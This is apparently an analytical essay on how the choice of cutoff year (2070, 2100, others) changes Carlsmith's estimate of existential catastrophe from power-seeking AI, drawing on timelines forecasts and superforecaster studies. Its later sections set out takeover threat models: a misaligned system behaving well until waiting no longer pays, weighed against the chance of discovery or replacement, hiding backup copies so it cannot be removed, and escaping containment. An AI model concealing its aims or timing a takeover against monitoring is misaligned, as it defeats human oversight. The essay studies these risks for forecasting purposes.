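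Suppose that companies could build APS systems from 2050 but hold back until 2075. Premise one is true by 2070. Premise two depends on their reason for holding back. If cheaper, narrower programs do all the same work, there isn't much incentive to build APS systems and premise two is false. If an international ban stops them, the incentives may be as strong as ever, and premise two can be true. So can premise three, since it compares systems that people might build. (Carlsmith does count regulation and liability among the things that make a risky system less attractive to deploy, so a harsh enough ban might make premise three false.)

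Premise four is false whatever the answers to those questions, because no APS system is deployed by 2070. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed when it leaves the laboratory for a position of influence in the world. But if the companies build the systems in 2050 and keep them locked up, one might escape, which he calls "unintentional deployment", and premise four could then be true.

The 65% for premise four is therefore where most of the chance of a long ban should be counted, and it isn't obvious that Carlsmith gave it much weight there. Besides the warning from earlier accidents, his reasons for doubting premise four are that the systems may have limited abilities or short-term aims and that everyone has strong reasons to avoid mistakes costing trillions. He takes premises two and three to mean that "we're likely building" dangerous systems, and he says he has assumed throughout that at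 least some people will "barrel ahead anyway".

That assumption is reasonable but far from certain. Carlsmith himself gives examples of restraint, noting that people avoid human cloning mainly for ethical rather than technological reasons. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more countries with nuclear weapons, and more use of them, than the world had seen by 2021. He raises these cases when discussing how people might respond to AI failures, including with large-scale bans, but cloning shows that people can also decline to use a technology before a disaster forces them to.

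In the world just described, moving the cutoff from 2070 to 2100 doesn't affect premise one, which has been true since 2050, but it gives premise four another thirty years to become true. A reader who changes the date and adjusts only premise one will miss this effect. The wait from 2050 to 2075 is part of the lag as the term is used here, even though it comes before anyone has built anything.

Suppose, for illustration, that given premises one to three, there is a 20% chance that companies hold back until after 2070, and that Carlsmith's 65% for premise four already allows for this. If they don't hold back, the probability of premise four is about 81% (65% divided by 80%). If the cutoff is late enough that the systems have certainly arrived and no company is still holding back, the product comes to 9.9%. That is 1.92 times his estimate for 2070, well above the ceiling of 1.54. The calculation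 assumes that waiting does not make the systems safer, although safety would be the purpose of waiting.

### Timelines in 2026

Carlsmith's 65% estimate for premise one dates from 2021. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group had shortened its timelines in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. Both points bear on premise one, which a forecaster with short timelines would now put much closer to certainty.

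Two of the reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, now publish forecasts with the AI Futures Project. They predict when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete had been growing faster than they expected.

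The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in its next quarterly update and added a simpler way to estimate the date. It starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts this at 2 today and thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. He estimates that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

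Present-day uplift is uncertain, though, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, with his other numbers unchanged, delays the milestone by two years, to the spring of 2030. The delay could change whether an Automated Coder arrives by the start of 2030, but not whether it arrives by 2070.

The same update addresses the difference between when a system becomes feasible and when someone builds it. The group admitted that it had not been clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if nobody slowed AI down. Its published notes had implied one reading while some of its forecasters were using the other. It now assumes that work goes as fast as is technically feasible. This brings its forecasts closer to premise one, but they may still be too high as estimates of that premise, because a government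 that slows research could delay when APS systems become feasible as well as when anyone builds them.

Brendan Halstead, the group's third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model gave about 70% and 90%, which he thought was too confident.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. If this does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

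Some of the gap between the two groups comes from what they were forecasting. An Automated Coder only has to be good at software. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

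But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project forecasts a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead thinks it quite unlikely that such an AI would arrive more than five years after an Automated Coder.

Neither milestone is the same as an APS system. Carlsmith's threshold is low enough that systems could meet it long before they met the institute's definition of AGI. The choice of milestone can greatly change the probability of premise one. The superforecasters who gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 gave only 40% to AGI by the same year, and Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justified so large a gap. A later date can multiply the risk estimate by at most 1.25 if premise one starts at 80%, and by at most 2.5 if it starts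 at 40%.

To compare the cutoff's effect under these timelines, one can treat each as a forecast for premise one, keep Carlsmith's 7.9% as the risk given arrival, and ignore any lag. For the institute's experts, multiplying their 80% by the conditional chances gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and filling in evenly between those points gives about 63% by 2070. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians from separate questions. Halstead's probability of non-arrival halves between 2030 and 2035, and the table assumes that it keeps halving every five years. The constant rate is the earlier illustration, in which the chance of arrival reaches 65% by 2070.

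| Cutoff | Constant rate | Institute's experts | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.4% | no figure | 4.7% |
| 2040 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| 2070 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 2100 | 6.4% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

The experts' figures are close to Carlsmith's own estimate for 2070, but they were forecasting a more demanding kind of system five years later. Their figure for 2070 would presumably have been higher if the institute had asked about APS systems. The choice between 2070 and 2100 still matters for them, as it did for Carlsmith in 2021, because the later date adds 1.3 percentage points.

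On Halstead's timelines, that choice makes almost no difference, but moving the cutoff from 2030 to 2040 adds 2.4 points, twice as much as with the constant rate. The gap between the 2030 and 2040 estimates wouldn't keep growing if timelines became even shorter. If somebody were 95% sure that APS systems would arrive before 2030, there would be at most a 5% chance that they would first arrive in the following decade, so any large difference between the two estimates would have to come from lag or from a change in the danger.

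Short timelines also make a 2070 estimate depend less on when the systems will arrive and more on the risk once they do. Lifland's 2022 estimate of 30% combined a 65% chance that the systems would arrive by 2070 (premise one) with a 46% risk if they did. If he now put premise one near 100% and kept the rest of his review, his estimate would rise to about 46% without his becoming any more pessimistic about misalignment. A forecaster with such short timelines would have to choose a much earlier date, such as 2030 or 2035, for those timelines to still affect the estimate.

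## Whether the danger depends on when capable systems arrive

The tables so far give every arrival the same 7.9% chance of leading to catastrophe, whether it comes in 2030 or 2090. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it isn't very plausible. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Carlsmith's credence in premise three partly reflects his view that fifty years is a long time to learn how to control what AI systems aim at. A later cutoff adds less risk than the tables show if time does help, and more if later systems are more dangerous.

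### Why later systems might be safer

The simplest argument that later arrival is safer is that people will have done more research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. On those figures, the risk would be about 32% for an arrival in 2040 and would reach zero in 2072.

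He calls both numbers very uncertain, and the straight line is a guess too. He expects progress to speed up as more researchers join and to slow down as the easy problems run out, and he supposes that such effects roughly cancel out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of two countries racing to build AGI, assumes diminishing returns instead. The chance that AGI is aligned starts near zero with no safety research and climbs towards certainty, with each year adding less than the one before. The curve 1 − e^(−λτ) has this shape, where τ is the research time and λ is the rate of learning.

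The shape of the decline in risk matters for the choice of cutoff. If most of the safety gains come early, systems that arrive in 2070 and 2090 could be about equally dangerous, even though both are much safer than systems that arrive in 2030. On McAleese's line, every arrival between 2072 and 2100 is safe, so moving the cutoff from 2072 to 2100 adds no risk. Both works assume that research reduces the risk, but neither offers evidence of how fast.

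Other arguments concern the state of the world when capable systems arrive. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 future, the United States government has made no major investment in AI safety, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. In the 2035 future, governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at roughly today's level, and in the 2045 future, people working on safety have had twenty years to find better plans.

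The number of those people could grow greatly. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has grown 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027, its resources would be two to six times larger by 2035 and roughly six to 56 times larger by 2045. The upper figure seems very optimistic, and Forethought warns that the movement might die out or drift from its values.

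Forethought also expects that if AI research is automated later, the progress from that point to superintelligence (the takeoff) will be slower. One reason is that a late takeoff is more likely to depend on better chip designs or more chip factories, which improve AI more slowly than better software does and will probably be automated later. Another reason is that if each improvement is hard to find, capable systems both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. A slow takeoff gives people more warning and more time to use AI systems they trust to oversee stronger ones they don't trust.

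The speed of takeoff may matter more than the date AGI arrives. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests that many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI very soon, but expect a long wait between AGI and the changes that would make it dangerous. If so, evidence that AGI is close won't do much to resolve their disagreement with people who worry more.

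### Why waiting might not help

Safety researchers may learn rather little until they have the dangerous system to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress before AGI exists, because nobody yet knows its design. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they can't test AGI itself. Once they have it, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the earlier moderate pace, and very slow progress after that.

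On this view, the calendar date matters less than how long people study the finished system before deploying it widely. A system finished in 2040 and tested for two years might be safer than one finished in 2090 and released the same week. This weakens the case for later arrival without refuting it, because fifty years of moderate progress could still amount to a lot. Bostrom concludes that in many cases people should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly. His recommendation doesn't require early systems to be safer, because he is weighing the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of age or disease while they waited.

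Economic models of takeoff show how much a single year might matter at that stage. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Gan uses a 75% risk for a takeoff at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. As a rough illustration, one extra year of research beforehand would cut that hazard to about 0.49 and the risk to about 39%.

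In these models, one year takes off 36 points, compared with one point in McAleese's estimate. Most of the difference comes from when the research happens, since the models begin with an AI that can already automate software engineering. The 0.36 therefore can't be applied to every year between 2040 and 2090. It is uncertain even for the period it describes because, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

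Early research may also study the wrong kind of system. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values before anyone trains them to behave well. Forethought thinks this may make them unusually safe compared with, for example, systems that learn from scratch to win strategy games. A superintelligence that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, but one that arrives in 2090 might not. Forethought calls this the most convincing consideration against its view, but still thinks it "quite likely" that the overall risk is lower on longer timelines.

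### Cheap hardware and the reason for the delay

Later systems could also be more dangerous if computing power is abundant when they arrive, a situation called a hardware overhang. McAleese thinks only a few companies or countries with large budgets will be able to afford a superintelligent AI at first. As hardware gets cheaper, more groups can build one, and at worst anyone could build one on a personal computer. Having more groups makes a reckless race more likely and agreement harder. Small laboratories may also have no safety team.

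But it's not clear that this makes late *arrival* more dangerous. Arrival, in the sense of premise one, is when the systems first become affordable. If they are delayed by hardware, only the richest groups will be able to build them at first, whether in 2040 or 2090. Other groups will become able to build them in the years after arrival. The overhang is a problem for late arrival when the missing ingredient is an idea. If somebody finds the right algorithm in 2090, after chips have been getting cheaper for decades, thousands of groups might be able to run it immediately on a very large scale.

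Accumulated hardware can also improve safety if developers use it for that purpose. In Gan's scenario, the available computing power quadruples every year. A laboratory that waits a year can therefore repeat its original research programme, at the original speed, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Gan finds that this policy could reduce the risk from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only a little more productive than the minimum needed to meet his limits on danger and delay. The result depends on the laboratory not using the extra computing power to go faster, and a competitor might well use its own that way.

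The risk from a late arrival depends partly on why AGI was late. A forecast that assumes AGI in 2042 covers both worlds where AI was hard to build and worlds where something stopped people from building it. In a 2022 forecasting discussion, one commenter gave the example of a frightening accident that leads to a fifteen-year ban, which ends when North Korea builds AGI. In that world, AI is cheaper to make and takeoff is faster than in a world of steady, difficult progress. The commenter thought AI was probably survivable if the forecasters with long timelines were right about the technology, but gave higher risks for late arrival than that belief alone would suggest.

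If AGI arrives late, someone with short timelines needs a special explanation for the delay, so they have to think about such worlds more than someone with long timelines does. For the same reason, a low risk forecast for late arrivals isn't an estimate of what a deliberate delay would achieve. The AI Futures Project has called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay broadly in favour of being able to slow AI down, lists built-up AI progress among the trade-offs.

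### Forecasts by arrival period

Eli Lifland, writing as elifland (2022), opened *Forecasting thread*, the discussion with the North Korea example, by asking forum readers for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. His own answers, which he labelled exploratory, fell from 65% for the earliest period to 45% for the latest. He also gave the chance that AGI would arrive in each period, and these chances add up to 100%.

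The next month Metaculus opened a version of the question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). In the table, "contribution" is Lifland's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in a given period, multiplied by his estimate of the risk if it does. The readers' column shows the median of the about 40 votes for each period.

| AGI arrives | Lifland: chance of arrival | Lifland: risk | Contribution (points) | Readers: risk | Metaculus: risk |
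|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 | 87% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 | 75% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 | 65% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 | 46% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 | 34% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45 | | |

Lifland's total matches his earlier overall estimate of about 50%. Leaving out AGI that arrives after 2060 lowers the total by 17.1 percentage points, about a third, to 33.35%. This is the risk from AGI that arrives by 2060, but the catastrophe itself could come later because the question sets no deadline for it.

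His numbers fall only slowly because extra time clearly helps in only one of the three ways he thinks people might succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave 20% to success mostly through hard technical work, where extra time helps, and another 20% to success through technical work with a lot of help from governments and cooperation between developers. He was unsure whether extra time would help in that last case. More time would probably bring more warning incidents, but the leading developers by then might not care about alignment at all.

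The readers' medians fall much more steeply than Lifland's. Of the voters who answered for both the earliest and latest periods, only two thought the latest was more dangerous. The voters chose to take part in a discussion about AI risk, so the medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. At least one person also voted twice by accident. The Metaculus figures are lower but also fall by more than two thirds. Its question runs until 2125, and forecasters who correctly predict an existential catastrophe may not be alive to get credit for it. The thread doesn't define AGI, which makes all three columns harder to compare with Carlsmith's estimate for APS systems.

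Still, they can show how much error comes from assuming that the danger is the same whenever the systems arrive. Lifland's figures for arrivals up to 2060 give an average risk of 54% (33.35% divided by the 62% chance of arrival by then). Applying that average to later arrivals as well would give an eventual risk of 54%, but his actual total is about 50%. With the readers' medians and the same chances of arrival, the constant assumption gives 59%, while the correct total is just under 50%. With the Metaculus figures, the assumption gives 26% instead of 22%.

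So the mistake is small for Lifland but considerable for the readers. His probabilities for when capable systems will arrive are also out of date. His current timelines are much shorter, so the danger from systems that arrive after 2060 would add much less to the total risk.

More recent work rarely gives separate numbers for AI takeover. Forethought's note gives none, but it does estimate a related danger. Assuming the United States dominates advanced AI, one of the note's contributors puts the risk of a coup there at about 22% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 10% if by 2035 and 7% if by 2045. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't count coups by people, so these figures can't replace his premises, but they are an example of risk falling quickly and then levelling off the later that automation comes.

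Adding other countries changes the pattern. The same contributor puts the chance that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming no AI takeover, at 24% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. The rise after 2035 comes from a greater chance that China leads, which the contributor thinks would make such an outcome more likely. A danger can therefore fall with time for one reason and rise again for another, and the risk of AI takeover may not move in one direction either.

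### What happens to premises two to six

Carlsmith's credences in premises two to six are averages over arrival dates up to 2070, so changing the cutoff changes which dates they cover. His 40% for premise three, for example, reflects both how hard alignment would be for systems that arrive in 2030 and how hard it would be for systems that arrive in 2065.

Let p₂(a) be the chance that premise two is true if the systems arrive in year a, and p₃(a) the chance that premise three is true if premise two is as well. With f(a) for the chance of arrival in that year, as before, the credence in premise three for a cutoff at T is

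c₃ = Σ f(a) · p₂(a) · p₃(a) / Σ f(a) · p₂(a), adding over every year a up to T.

The average for premise three is weighted by p₂(a) because premise three assumes premise two, so years in which people would have little incentive to build APS systems count for less. The averages for premises four to six likewise give more weight to years in which the earlier premises are likely to hold.

Timing affects the probabilities of several premises. More alignment research should lower premise three, and better institutions and more warning incidents should lower premises four and five. However, a larger number of careless builders would raise premise four, and a sudden jump in capability would raise premise five. How far these effects cancel out is a matter of judgment, but given an estimate of each, their combined effect on the total probability is easy to calculate.

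The following figures use the earlier illustration, in which the yearly chance of arrival is constant and any catastrophe follows immediately. They keep Carlsmith's 5.1% risk by 2070 and change only the danger of systems that arrive later.

| Risk from an arrival after 2070 | Risk by 2100 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 4.0% (half as dangerous) | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| 7.9% (equally dangerous) | 6.4% | 7.9% |
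| 15.8% (twice as dangerous) | 7.8% | 10.7% |

The ceiling of 1.54 times the 2070 estimate applies only when later systems are as dangerous as earlier ones. If later systems are twice as dangerous, the eventual risk is just over twice the risk by 2070. If they are perfectly safe, extending the cutoff leaves the total unchanged.

Anyone who adjusts the premises by hand can check that the total risk does not fall when the cutoff moves later. Suppose a reader moves the cutoff from 2070 to 2100, raises premise one from 65% to 82%, and lowers premise three from 40% to 30% because people will have had longer to work on alignment. The product is 4.9%, which is impossible if the reader still accepts 5.1% for 2070, because the risk by 2100 includes the risk by 2070. The reader has mistakenly applied the 30% to systems that arrive before 2070, which do not benefit from the extra research. If the 30%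 applies only to arrivals between 2070 and 2100, the average for premise three falls to about 38% and the risk by 2100 is 6.1%.

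## Catastrophes after the date from systems built before it

A 2070 cutoff leaves out the risk from systems built after 2070 and from systems built before 2070 that take control after it. The second group accounted for only 0.8 percentage points in the ten-year-lag example, but the ten-year lag was an assumption. The group's actual share of the risk depends on why a misaligned system would leave people in charge for years, and on which moment counts as the catastrophe.

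### Why a takeover might take years

A misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for years because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. Carlsmith suggests its incentives could eventually change, for example if other misaligned systems disrupted civilisation so badly that it no longer benefited from cooperating.

How long a system would wait before trying to take control depends on how much its chance of success would improve and how likely people are to discover its aims or replace it with a newer model first. As an invented example, suppose a system gets one attempt, with a 70% chance of success now and a 95% chance in five years, when the world has more automated factories and weapons for it to use. If the chance of discovery or replacement is 5% a year, the system has a 77% chance of lasting five years, so waiting gives it about a 74% chance of success overall (77%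 of 95%), slightly better than acting now. If the chance of discovery or replacement is 10% a year, waiting gives it only a 56% chance of success, and it does better by acting now.

So the lag depends partly on what people do. Closer monitoring catches more misaligned systems, but it also gives the ones it misses a reason to act sooner. Frequent replacement also gives a system a reason to act sooner, unless it expects its successor to share its aims. A system that cares only about this week's task has no reason to wait.

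Systems that companies deployed decades apart might also turn against people in the same year, because one system's attempt creates an opportunity for the others. The lag after deployment could then be thirty years for the oldest system and two years for the newest.

Good behaviour up to 2070 would be weak evidence that the danger had passed. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to make fewer visible attempts at gaining power, whether or not they are better aligned, because they can better predict what people would catch. He says the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen.

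People might also discover a misaligned system, fail to remove it, and settle for living with it. It might have so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that would make a long fight ruinous. People could then agree to share power with it or confine it to one area of activity. Premise five would still be false, because it requires nearly all of humanity to lose power permanently. But Carlsmith doubts that such a settlement would last, since the system would still seek more power and keep getting chances to take it.

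Suppose a settlement like this begins in 2065 and people lose 3% of their remaining influence every year. This rate is only illustrative, since nobody can measure influence that precisely. They would still have 86% of it in 2070, about half in 2088 and a tenth in 2141. The decline isn't inevitable, because people could use the same years to get better at detecting bad behaviour and to build systems they can trust. Still, some of the 60% chance that Carlsmith gives to premise five being false could come from worlds where people are slowly losing influence in 2070, though he doesn't say how much.

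Humanity could also lose control without any system seizing it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* mentions "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" (quoted in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). This is now often called gradual disempowerment. A company might let AI choose its suppliers, then set its prices, then plan its strategy, while governments hand over their own work in the same way. Each step can be sensible because the AI is faster and cheaper. Taking the work back gets harder as people lose the skills to do it, and a company that tries may fall behind its competitors. This process could easily take longer than the time left before 2070.

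However, a later cutoff wouldn't necessarily bring the slow slide into dependence on AI into Carlsmith's estimate. He counts only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking, so he would exclude a slide that happened without it, whatever the cutoff. He is also concerned only with disempowerment that people didn't choose, and thinks that sharing power with AI may eventually be right.

The slow slide could involve power-seeking if the systems encourage it. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. But premise four requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a peaceful slide might not cause that until very late. According to the forum post, Ord's 10% for "unaligned" AI might or might not include the slow slide, so it may cover different outcomes from Carlsmith's estimate as well as a different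 period.

### Which year counts

Each of these processes takes time, so a forecaster has to decide which point in the process counts as the catastrophe. Suppose APS systems first become feasible to build in 2056. Two years later a company deploys a misaligned one, which behaves well. By 2066 it has hidden so many copies of itself that people could no longer remove it, although nobody knows this and governments still run their countries. In 2073 it openly takes control. People resist until 2091, when their last serious attempt to regain control fails.

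| Moment that counts as the catastrophe | Year | Counts by 2070? | Risk by 2070 if every catastrophe followed this schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can no longer recover control | 2066 | Yes | 4.5% |
| People visibly lose control | 2073 | No | 3.9% |
| It is clear that the loss is permanent | 2091 | No | 2.0% |

The last column uses the constant yearly chance of arrival and a 7.9% risk for each arrival. The three moments come 10, 17 and 35 years after arrival. The eventual risk is 7.9% in every row, so people who agree completely about what will happen could still give estimates for 2070 that differ by more than a factor of two.

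The year 2091 seems the worst choice of the three. If the loss of control in 2073 lasts forever, it was already permanent in 2073, even though nobody could prove it then. People get the evidence in 2091, which matters for deciding who won a bet, but premise five is about the disempowerment itself.

It's harder to choose between 2066 and 2073. In 2066 people still pass laws and the laws still take effect, so it would be odd to call people disempowered. A literal reading of premise five therefore favours 2073. But Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe depends on which futures civilisation can realistically reach, and the good ones are already out of reach by 2066, which favours the earlier date. Premise six treats the disempowerment and the catastrophe as the same event, so a forecaster has to give them the same date.

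Ord's definition doesn't settle the matter either, because he deliberately doesn't specify how to measure humanity's potential. One option he considers is the value of the best future open to us. In 2066 a freak solar storm might still destroy every copy of the system, so the best future might remain open, though very unlikely. Carlsmith sees a general problem with this option. Even after a takeover, a wonderful future would be "open" in the sense that the AI could choose to create it, much as a person could jump out of a window but won't.

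Using the expected value of the future, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability, avoids that problem, but bad news can then lower the expected value without changing anything in the world. Carlsmith's example is that learning the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. In the scenario, the catastrophe might count as happening on the day somebody found the hidden copies. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this problem.

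People may lose the ability to recover control gradually. Their chance of success might fall from 80% to 40% to 5% over several years, and a forecaster would have to choose how low it must be before control counts as unrecoverable. In the example of shared power, the date of the catastrophe is 2088 if people must have lost half their influence, and 2141 if they must have lost nine tenths.

The best choice depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone deciding how to reduce the risk should care most about 2066, since nothing people do after that will help. A forecasting contest needs an event judges can see, which favours 2073. Carlsmith wanted readers to live to see his claims tested, and that also favours 2073.

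### What the superforecasters answered

In one study, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked the same group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, about both a short period and a long one. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund. Open Philanthropy then took over the project and recommended a $231,000 contract for it.

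In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their probabilities independently. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added forecasts there too. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

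| | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 reviewers working alone | Larger group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
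| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The larger group thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. They differed most on premise five, which the group put at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%. The group expected people to stop misaligned systems even after a disaster costing trillions.

Like some experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate forecasting project, Carlsmith kept most of his disagreement with the superforecasters, though he lowered his estimate somewhat. Few of their written arguments persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on premise six, which he considers more a matter of ethics than of forecasting. His reluctance is reasonable, but replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise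 the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The group also estimated a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential because people lose control of AGI. The Future Fund's own question was similar but set no deadline for the catastrophe, and the fund's estimate was 15%.

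Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI exists by 2070 and a catastrophe follows by 2200. The group put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 1%. If both figures concerned the same systems and the same outcome, the difference of 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4%, would be the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and the catastrophe happens after that year.

Those numbers would also imply a long lag between AGI's arrival and catastrophe. Suppose AGI has a 6% chance of leading to catastrophe whenever it arrives, and the catastrophe always comes the same number of years later. For the risk by 2070 to be 1%, the chance that AGI arrives early enough must be about 17% (1% divided by 6%). On the group's timelines, the chance of arrival reaches 17% in about 2047, so the lag would be about 23 years.

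### Why the two figures don't match

The two questions are too different to support that finding, though it would be important if true. One difference is the systems they cover. The 1% covers catastrophes from APS systems, which the group thought 80% likely by 2070, while the 2.4% covers only worlds with AGI by then, which they thought 40% likely. If half of the 1% came from worlds with APS systems but no AGI, only 0.5 points should be subtracted from the 2.4%, leaving 1.9 points for later catastrophes instead of 1.4.

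Dividing each figure by the chance that the system arrives by the given date gives a risk of 1.25% for APS systems by 2070 and 6% for AGI by 2200. This doesn't solve the problem, because the nearly fivefold difference could come partly from the extra time and partly from AGI being more capable and therefore more dangerous.

The wording of the outcome could account for the whole gap. The group thought permanent disempowerment only 40% likely to be an existential catastrophe, so their 1% corresponds to about a 2.5% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. The AGI question has no separate step for judging whether disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster who counted any permanent loss of control could reach 2.5% without expecting any catastrophes after 2070. Forecasters who applied the same standard to both questions wouldn't do this, but the two figures don't show how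 many applied the same standard. The AGI question also counts accidental loss of control that involves no power-seeking.

The estimate for later catastrophes also depends on whether it uses the group's stated 1% or the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their probabilities for each premise. Subtracting 0.2% from 2.4% leaves 2.2 points. For the original 21 reviewers, the product is higher than the stated risk: their premises multiply to 0.9%, but their median overall risk was 0.3%. The median of the overall answers needn't equal the product of the medians for each premise, because the person with the median answer changes from one premise to the next.

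Some reviewers' overall estimates also differed from the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. One AI expert's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but the expert put the overall risk at 15%. The survey asked reviewers whether multiplying gave a different result from estimating the risk directly, so some of these differences may have been deliberate. The published table of individual forecasts omits the answers to the AGI questions, so readers can't tell from it how much each person's estimate rises with the longer period.

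Even if the questions matched perfectly, they wouldn't isolate the risk from systems built before 2070. A catastrophe in 2180 from an AGI built in 2150 counts towards the 6% as long as some AGI existed by 2070.

The longer period probably explains some of the gap, since anyone who expects a lag should give a higher figure for 2200 than for 2070. The study can't show how much, because Good Judgment didn't ask about the same systems and the same outcome with both deadlines.

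### A period that starts at arrival

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who was then co-chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used a different period in his 2023 estimate. He gave a 28% chance that, if people produce a "minimal menace" AI by the end of 2070, an existential catastrophe attributable to that system follows within the next 100 years. His wording most naturally means 100 years from when people produce the system, but it could also mean 100 years from 2023.

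He explains the term in *Re existential security, what are your AGI timelines*, a forum discussion. A minimal menace is an AI that can cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He takes the phrase from the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire and prefers it to "AGI" because he has trouble working out what "AGI" refers to. He tentatively gives such a system a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. These figures allow for wars, regulation and the possibility that humanity goes extinct first.

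His 28% is much higher than the superforecasters' 6%. The length of the period can't explain the difference, because his period is 100 years and theirs gives a system that arrives by 2070 at least 130 years. He also counts only catastrophes attributable to the system itself. More likely explanations are his greater pessimism and his stronger condition, since a minimal menace can cause a catastrophe by definition, while an AGI might be unable to take over the world.

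Wildeford's chance of arrival by 2070 is between 50% and 80%. Multiplying that by the 28% chance of a catastrophe within 100 years of arrival gives between 14% and 22%. He separately gave a 10% chance that by 2100 a rogue AI will either rule the world or have killed everyone. These estimates again cover different outcomes, so the gap between them may not be the effect of a lag between arrival and catastrophe. The 28% might include a dictator using AI to take over the world, which Wildeford listed separately at 4% by 2100. Adding that to the 10% gives 14%, which equals the lower end of the range.

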